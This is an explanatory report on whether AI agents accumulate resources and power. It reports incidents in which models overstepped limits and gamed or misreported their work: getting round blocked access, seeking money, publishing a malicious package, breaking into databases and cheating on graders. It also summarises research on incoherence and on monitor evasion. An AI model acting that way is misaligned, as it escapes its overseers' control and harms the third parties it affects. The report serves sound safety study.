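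Carlsmith distinguishes shaping what an AI wants from shaping its options, and points out that societies use both approaches to prevent crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors. An agent's unreliability limits its options without anyone having to design the limit. As agents become more reliable, companies can replace that limit with better monitoring and tighter permissions, which lower even a competent agent's chance of gaining power. Carlsmith thinks the hardest case is an AI that could easily take power by many routes. It would have little reason to worry about failure, and it could probably find a route that its scruples did not rule out.

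### Acquisition prompted by failure

Most documented acquisitions look much less patient than this. They come from agents that have run into an obstacle.

In his 80,000 Hours episode, Wiblin explains that companies train agents to be very aggressive about solving problems, or about convincing people that they have solved them, and give them limited computing power for each task. An agent that is running short of computing power can therefore improve its chance of finishing by finding more. Wiblin considers this the main reason a model might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026.

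In one of his examples, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a supplied password to reach GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, but the account had run out of credits. Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 and that the scoring program checked only the final output. It then searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that one instead. As with the Codex session that spent $453, the agent had lost its authorised supply of computing and found another. This time nobody had to pay, but the agent departed from an instruction it had acknowledged.

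METR has gathered many cases of agents going beyond what their users wanted. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 of them, from three sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Public documents, searched by an AI agent | 24 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour that stays within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or an attempted shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier, using how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing for overreach,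 and how hard it would have been to discover reliably for deception.

Twenty-five of the incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. In one case Wiblin describes, a model facing a very hard cryptographic puzzle used an exploit to trick the program that checked its answer, and had designed the exploit to erase itself afterwards. But no agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them, if someone had applied it.

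The collection cannot show how common such behaviour is. METR chose the 18 incidents from its own evaluations because they seemed the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from the system cards that Anthropic publishes alongside its models, which may reflect fuller disclosure rather than worse behaviour. The grader is also a model whose own system card supplied incidents. METR could include only incidents that had come to light, which partly explains why none involved successful concealment. It could not rule out that companies had failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

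Cheating rates are better evidence that difficulty matters. In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% and 10% for its two predecessors. Companies report much lower rates on ordinary tasks.

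The pattern predates those models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across a broad set of tasks, but that it eventually cheated in every run of one demanding machine-learning task. However, some tasks also make it easier to tamper with the scoring, so difficulty may not be the only reason an agent cheats more often on them.

In 2025, clear instructions were not enough to stop agents from cheating on one task tested by METR. Rogero cites METR's results, in which agents cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. When the prompt asked them to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended, they cheated in 95% of runs. These figures are a poor guide to current models.

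Cheating on a test involves acquiring resources only when the agent needs extra access to cheat. Rogero argues that agents often escalate when people block an easier path, moving from searching for leaked answers to working around restrictions and, in one case, to coordinated cyberattacks. This sequence combines incidents involving different models at different companies, so no single agent went through all of it. But some steps did follow directly from a block. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

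The clearest search for money was in one of the four incidents that Anthropic examined in September 2026. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve hidden data. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that programmers use to install Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. So it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency.

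Both attempts failed. The model then found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and registered an account. It published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed. It used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. Its failure to get money did not stop the attack, because the model needed only one of several routes to work.

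Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic doubted that this explained its behaviour. When researchers reran the model from points midway through the transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, it acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Milder versions of the same behaviour have turned up outside that kind of exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, described cases on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases fell into four groups:

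- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have

All but the last gave the model access that someone had tried to withhold, which makes them small acquisitive steps. The form submissions were a different sort of mistake. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a police site to say that it might have information about a murder. The model gained nothing from this and had not been blocked from doing it.

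Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Few of these accounts count the runs in which nothing went wrong. One exception is a capture-the-flag exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave to Mythos 5. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the cybersecurity safeguards that come with general releases were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That rate of about one in five is high, but the model had been told to attack something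 and was running without those safeguards.

If agents acquire resources when they fail, better agents might acquire less, because they would get stuck less often. The evidence on this is mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though one company's models were an exception in each. In a third study he cites, more capable models cheated less. People also tend to give better agents harder work, which may keep agents close to the limit of what they can do. If so, improved agents would get around obstacles more effectively but still meet them almost as often.

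### Serving a task and accumulating resources

A natural objection is that none of this is accumulation, because in each case the agent took whatever would help it finish its assignment and had no use for it afterward.

Anthropic's September assessment of four incidents supports this reading. The models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to end the task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, and turned to a free email service when it could not get the money. An agent that valued money for general use would have had reason to keep looking for it.

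The reply is persuasive as a description of these agents, but it is a weaker reason for confidence about later ones, because instrumental convergence never required a desire for power. Omohundro's chess robot would seek computing power and money only to win at chess. The documented cases differ from the feared ones in how much the task called for and how long it lasted. The runs in the September assessment each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent told to help a company grow over five years, one of Carlsmith's examples of a plausible assignment, would have a use for money and access throughout. The protection in the documented cases therefore comes largely from the tasks being short, and companies are working to make tasks longer.

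Habits learned on tasks may also spread. Successful cheating raises an agent's score during training, so training can strengthen the tendency to cheat. Rogero describes Anthropic research from 2025 in which a model that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. This is some evidence that cheating on tasks can lead to broader misconduct, though deception and sabotage are different from gathering resources.

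Inclinations can also differ sharply between closely related models, so a reassuring record for one model is limited evidence about the next. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

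The OpenAI case comes closest to accumulation. When the company discovered that its models had administrator control of an internal system, it revoked their access, fixed the flaws they had exploited and continued training. Within days, according to Rogero, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. They seem to have wanted better scores rather than control of OpenAI's systems. But they had used unauthorised access for more than two months, and they regained part of that access after OpenAI revoked it.

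## The case that long-task failures are random rather than acquisitive

Some researchers think that a capable agent that fails at a long task usually does so because it loses track of what it is doing, and that it would fail differently on another attempt. Such an agent could still cause serious accidents, but it would be unlikely to build up money or access steadily, because its mistakes would not consistently have the same effect. These researchers expect consistency like that of OpenAI's models, which regained access to an internal system within days of losing it, to be unusual on long tasks.

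Agents do lose track of what they are doing. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, describes agents that forget an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from their goal. The stronger claim, that failures become more random as tasks get longer, comes mainly from one study.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The researchers ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into statistical bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the right one, so it captures errors that recur in the same direction. Variance is the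 scatter of individual runs around that average.

Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence is variance divided by error, and over a set of tasks it is total variance divided by total error. A value of 0% means the model makes the same error every time, and 100% means all of its error comes from variance.

Suppose a program scores a coding task as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An agent that passes eight runs out of ten has an average score of 0.8, which is 0.2 short of perfect, so its squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

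| Runs passed out of 10 | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |

On a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence always equals the pass rate, so an agent can become much more reliable and more "incoherent" at the same time.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about subjects such as being switched off.

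In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs of above-median and below-median length on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. In one example, picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every run.

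This comparison doesn't establish that long reasoning makes a model erratic. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long argument can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The extra scatter would then come from the questions, not the models. Letting the models think for longer, by raising their reasoning budgets, also slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

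Model size predicted incoherence less well than length did, and its effect varied more. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on general-knowledge questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest ones.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each model learned to predict the next step from its current position. The researchers then let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps from thousands of starting points, and measured how far the end points were from the target on average (bias) and how widely they scattered (variance). As the models grew from about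 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance. They concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of steps.

If agents develop in the same way, an imperfect agent would pursue the right goal clumsily, which is much less worrying than pursuing the wrong goal skillfully. But the experiment gave the models a single goal and demonstrated it correctly at every step, whereas agents that earn a higher score by cheating are trained less consistently toward the right goal.

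In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues say their results are evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They add that models could still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that training did reward. In the paper, they expect this kind of error to dominate as models improve, because greater ability makes behavior less random but does not correct a flawed goal.

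The exception covers much of the relevant behaviour. In most of the documented acquisitions, agents were trying to finish a task or get a better score, and companies train them hard to do both. The argument from randomness applies better to an agent that developed a desire for resources by accident than to one that learned in training that taking them helps it succeed.

### Random drift in repeated runs

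In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) proposes how chance could make a capable agent fail. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. In 515 of the 2,286 pairings of a model with a task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Lee argues that neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain these differences, because both were the same in each attempt. The attempts differed in the random sampling by which a model chooses its words and actions.

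Lee then looked for what the successful runs had in common. For each task, Lee defined the "canonical path" as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid circularity, Lee left out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's adherence was the number of tools it shared with that set, divided by the total number of distinct tools in the run and the set.

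Within the mixed pairings, successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee estimates that this difference corresponds to about a five-point increase in the chance of success. The gap was undetectable in the first half of a run and clear only near the end. One off-path call raised the chance that the next would also be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%.

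In one example, GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub. It made the same first five calls in a successful run and a failed one. In the successful run, it finished on the sixth call. In the failed run, it switched to a different tool for fetching web pages, made 32 more off-path calls and never wrote the file it needed.

The comparison is good evidence that chance often decides which of an agent's runs fail, but weaker evidence that leaving the path causes the failure. An agent already failing may try unusual tools because nothing else has worked, which would also produce a gap that appears late. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference between runs could affect both adherence and success, and proposes an experiment to settle the question. Lee's estimate that restarting the least adherent third of runs would raise their success rate from 45% to 54% comes from a calculation, not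 a trial.

Random drift also accounts for only a minority of the failures in these data. In 65% of the pairings, the model failed all three times, and those pairings contain about 85% of the failed runs. Some of these models might have succeeded on a fourth attempt, and their three failures may have differed. Even so, most of the failures came from models that had not shown they could do the task.

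Stronger models were also more consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 had mixed results on 47% of the tasks it solved at least once, compared with 100% for the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that trend continues, more capable models will lose some of the randomness that is supposed to provide protection.

Drift may be harmful, since an agent that turns to a credential or service outside its assignment has also left the usual path. Lee recorded which tools agents called but not whether they had permission to use them, so the study cannot show how often drift leads to an acquisitive step.

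### Measurements on other models

Later studies find plenty of run-to-run variation but disagree about how much of an agent's failure it explains. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that larger models were often less consistent between runs, even though they generally did better on robustness, safety and judging their own confidence. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range coding model, on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. All but one of the cases it failed were therefore ones it could sometimes pass, whereas most failures in Toolathlon were on tasks the model never completed.

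Task difficulty probably explains much of this difference. An agent looks consistent on tasks far below or far above its ability, and erratic on tasks near its limit. A high incoherence score may therefore reflect the choice of tasks more than the agent's character.

Some failures are consistent in a way that pass-or-fail scoring would miss. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 could follow paths in an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Random guesses would almost never match. The task is short and visual, so the figures don't carry over to long projects, but they show that newer models can be strongly consistent in their errors.

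Most failures also seem to be mundane. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used human reviewers and an AI judge to examine 6,028 agent runs on hard tasks. The most common problems were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests. This is better evidence that failures are rarely acquisitive than that they are random, since a gap in knowledge can produce the same mistake repeatedly.

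### A consistent tendency beneath the noise

Critics of the Hot Mess paper mostly accept that errors vary more on longer tasks, but they object to its conclusion about safety. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning of the word. By the technical definition, a model that makes very few errors, nearly all of them random, could count as extremely incoherent while being highly effective at whatever it was doing.

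The random share of an agent's errors can also rise while its consistent tendency, the dangerous part, stays the same. Suppose an agent's squared bias is 0.05 on both a short task and a long one, while its variance grows from 0.05 to 0.45. Its incoherence then rises from 50% to 90% with no change in bias. A commenter in the discussion of RobertM's critique argued similarly that harder tasks cause more mistakes, so the random share will grow unless consistent misbehaviour grows as well.

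The measure can even count a recurring behavior as random. If the agent that passes eight runs out of ten spends both failed runs mining cryptocurrency, its incoherence is still 80%. It would be the same if the two failures had unrelated causes, because the score depends only on whether each run passed.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identified a related problem in the formula that Hägele and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. When a model's most common answer is correct, the formula counts all of its error on that question as variance. A model that answers correctly 70% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise would score close to 100% incoherence. If the two percentages were reversed, it would score about 43%. Hägele and colleagues mainly asked the leading models to give a probability for each answer, which avoids the simplest version of the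 problem, and reported similar results from both formats. But a bad habit that appears in only a minority of runs can be dangerous and still look like noise.

The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially of superintelligence. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract used "incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, apologised for parts of the blog post that he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He argued that a model whose errors are mostly variance is much better than one whose errors are mostly bias, because any unintended goal it pursues will probably differ between copies and over time. An AI secretly working towards its own ends would consistently produce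 an unwanted outcome, so its errors would count as bias.

The argument holds if the AI acts on its aims while researchers are measuring it. RobertM replied that a deceptive AI could look friendly but incoherent during the tests. Such an AI might make ordinary mistakes on science questions and never encounter an opportunity worth taking. The experiments also needed tasks with known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

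A better argument for inferring safety came from a commenter who reasoned that a highly competent agent with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it, so its failures would tend to look alike. Varied failures are then some evidence that competence has not outpaced alignment. Another participant objected that the best strategy is sometimes to act unpredictably, as in many competitive games. An agent trying to evade monitors would have a similar reason to vary its methods. The commenter who defended the inference called the evidence extremely weak, which seems about right.

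Over enough runs, even a faint tendency can outweigh the noise. For example, each run might change an agent's stock of access by a random amount, with an average gain of 0.01 units and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the right change is zero, 99% of the error is variance. But after 10,000 runs, the average gains add up to 100 units, while the random changes mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of only 10. This assumes that the runs are independent and that gains last from one run to the next. If people remove gains quickly, they have much less time to add up.

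### Sampling many runs and keeping the best

If failures are random, repetition can help an agent overcome them. Hägele and colleagues tested a version of this by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore reduces the random error that was supposed to provide the safety margin, but leaves any consistent tendency in place. They thought averaging would be impractical for most actions in the world, because an agent usually cannot undo one attempt before making another.

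An agent can still repeat work that has no outside consequences, such as writing a plan or testing an exploit on its own copy of a program. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a research problem where progress depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective. Claude Opus 4.6 found that change in only two of four runs, but anyone who ran it several times and kept the best result would probably get it.

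An agent can keep its best run only if it can recognise it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of failed runs on software tasks, and that a third of the runs it flagged had not failed. An agent with judgment this poor would often keep a bad plan. Judging a run is easier when the outcome is directly observable, such as whether a password works or a payment arrives. Mythos 5 needed no subtle judgment to learn that its search for money had failed and that the free email service worked.

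Random failure therefore protects least where success is easy to recognise and an agent can rehearse in private.

### Stable goals and recurring habits

An agent can often accumulate resources or power without a goal that persists across runs, contrary to what the argument from randomness assumes. A habit of looking for ways around whatever blocks its task can lead it to acquire more when it meets another obstacle, even if it has forgotten its last acquisition.

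*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes habits of this kind. The researchers studied agents that ran into ordinary errors, with no attacker and no harmful request, and found unsafe behaviour across model providers and sizes. They argue that stronger models are more creative at overcoming obstacles, which makes them more useful but can also lead them to unsafe shortcuts. Their evidence that the problem grows with ability comes mainly from the GPT-5 family. These failures are accidents in the sense that nobody intended them, but they are less random than a plant operator's distraction by poetry, because similar obstacles can keep prompting similar responses.

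*Strained Coherence* (2026) uses its title as the name for cases in which a coding agent states a conflict in its own reasoning and then acts without resolving it. In some of these cases, the agent recognises that a high score differs from the real goal and pursues the score anyway. Such an agent has not forgotten the relevant information or lost track of the task.

Habits can also depend heavily on circumstances. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that rewording a scenario changed the likelihood of illegal insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points, which is poor evidence of a stable desire for money. But if one wording reliably triggers the behaviour, thousands of agents with that wording in their instructions could misbehave in the same way. A company that used only that wording would then see uniform misbehaviour, even though the agents would look erratic to a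 researcher who tried many wordings.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between agents that lose important information during a long run, agents that never look for it, and agents that understand the situation but choose badly. Its author predicts that the first kind of failure causes most of the measured incoherence, and proposes testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision to see whether the agent changes course. If the prediction is right, an agent on a long task could forget a spending limit as easily as a plan to make money.

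Whether these habits lead to accumulation depends on what survives each run. The Codex session's spending left it with no lasting resource, but administrator rights in a shared system can remain useful to every later agent. With enough runs, agents with the same habit could build up considerable access in a poorly maintained system without coordinating or planning to.

Keeping that access while people try to remove it is a different problem. Agents would have to prepare for the next search before it began, and a habit of reacting to obstacles would not lead them to do that. It would take either one agent that could follow a plan for weeks or many agents working towards the same end. Random failure makes both difficult, and the argument is most convincing here.

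That obstacle may not last, since companies want agents that can stay with long projects. There is also some evidence that more reasoning makes models' stated preferences more consistent. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the small GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning on scored 58% on one measure of consistency, compared with 41% for the larger standard model with reasoning off. The gains were uneven across subjects. Separate runs can also coordinate without sharing a lasting goal if one leaves instructions that the next will follow. OpenAI's models have already used an internal system to pass each other messages.

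## How fast high-reliability horizons are growing

Random failure hinders sustained accumulation of resources and power only while agents often fail at long tasks. That period looks short on METR's software tasks, where the task length at which the best measured model succeeds 80% of the time rose from 25 minutes in August 2025 to about three hours in May 2026. But on the research work that OpenAI and Google give their own agents, estimates of this length for late 2026 are only around ten minutes. Forecasts of how long the safety margin will last depend heavily on which of these figures one trusts.

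### METR's figures up to mid-2026

METR's estimates for GPT-5 and some of the leading models that followed it show rapid growth.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours | 25 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 hours | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | — |
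| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | about 17 hours | beyond the reliable range | about 3 hours |

The first three 50% horizons come from METR's January 2026 release. GPT-5's 80% horizon comes from the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval.

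The rows are not fully comparable. METR measured GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its original tasks and the later models on an expanded set. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 3.6 hours on the expanded set, 55% longer than on the original. The Opus 4.5 figure also predates a March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on where the trend starts. METR found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019. For models released since 2023, the figure on the expanded task set was 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

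Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. The expanded set lowered METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for newer models, which steepened the trend. But the trend since 2024 was also faster on the original tasks, with a doubling time of 109 days.

Even well-informed forecasters have underestimated this growth. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast for software engineering was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours.

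Forecasts of the 80% horizon have erred in both directions. When METR released its GPT-5 results, a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, projected accelerating growth to an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's time horizon that year. The commenter was right, since even Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. But Mythos Preview reached about seven times GPT-5's figure the following spring, so the *AI 2027* forecast was off by months rather than years.

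### Whether the 80% horizon is catching up

The 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5, about ten times for Opus 4.6 and a little under six times for Mythos Preview. Earlier models had ratios of four to six. There is no clear sign in these figures that the ratio is shrinking, which would mean that agents were becoming dependable faster than growth in the headline 50% horizon suggests. Between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, both horizons grew a little over sevenfold. METR describes the two trends as "very similar" and expects horizons at still higher success rates to grow similarly.

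The ratio of ten for Opus 4.6 is probably an artefact of how METR fits its curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method heavily penalises such unlikely failures, so a few of them make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

METR demonstrated this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although a strictly better record should not make a model look less capable. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon dropped from ten to about four.

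Errors in the human times also inflate the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The same errors lower 80% horizons. A rough correction, applied with four different curves, gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6.8 to 7.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 74 to 90 minutes, with a ratio between five and six, in line with other models. METR warned against relying much on the corrected numbers, because the method extrapolates from the effect of adding noise to the effect of removing it.

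There is also a statistical reason to treat the ratio as constant. METR normally fits a separate slope, β, for each model, and this slope determines the ratio. But when METR compared about ten ways of fitting the data, the one that best predicted results on held-out tasks used the same slope, and so the same ratio, for every model. The data are therefore too noisy to establish that any model is unusually dependable or erratic for its 50% horizon.

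Like a 50% horizon, an 80% horizon is an average over tasks that an agent nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent given a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. An agent that can choose tasks it is good at will therefore be more reliable than its horizon implies.

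### The November 2026 update

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours, including its own figure for Mythos Preview, were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it needed harder tasks to measure that range.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported METR's results for public models on a new set of tasks, which includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The 50% horizon had been doubling every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is around 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra had thought likely for the end of the year.

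Continuing the trend gives a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. Growing from 40 hours in late November 2026 to 200 takes about 2.3 doublings. At the low end of the interval, 2.1 months per doubling, the horizon reaches 200 hours in April 2027, and at the high end, 4.9 months, it gets there in November 2027.

If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is now around eight hours and would reach 40 hours in July 2027. It would now be around ten hours if the fraction is a quarter, and four hours if it is a tenth. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the fraction stays at a fifth, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about eight months after the 50% horizon does. If the fraction stays at a tenth, the delay is about a year. Requiring higher reliability therefore extends the safety margin, but only by months.

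Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgment and feedback comes slowly. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. They graded the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The article also reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but both indicate that models are weaker at this work than at coding, and the ratings suggest that they are improving.

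Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a program can check the result at once. An agent trying to accumulate resources or power by keeping stolen access for months would get little feedback of that kind. It might not learn that it had aroused suspicion until someone shut it down. Its horizon for such an operation is probably well below its horizon for software tasks, though nobody has measured it. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

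### Faster progress at Anthropic

A constant doubling time may underestimate growth if AI is speeding up AI research. METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic. In findings published on November 5, it estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If a developer's horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months, they would double every 1.9 months at 1.9 times the pace.

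Some forecasters brought their dates forward because of the estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They now expect AI systems that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027. Before the update, the forecaster among them who expected such systems soonest had put the chance of their arriving before 2029 at 50%.

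Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and according to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The assessment was also not a controlled experiment.

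METR's trend for public models does not clearly show the same acceleration. Its new doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days it reported in January for models since 2024. But the uncertainty interval around the new estimate is wide enough to include a considerable speed-up, and the tasks have changed. Anthropic's internal models could also be improving faster than the models it sells.

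### Few long tasks and frequent cheating

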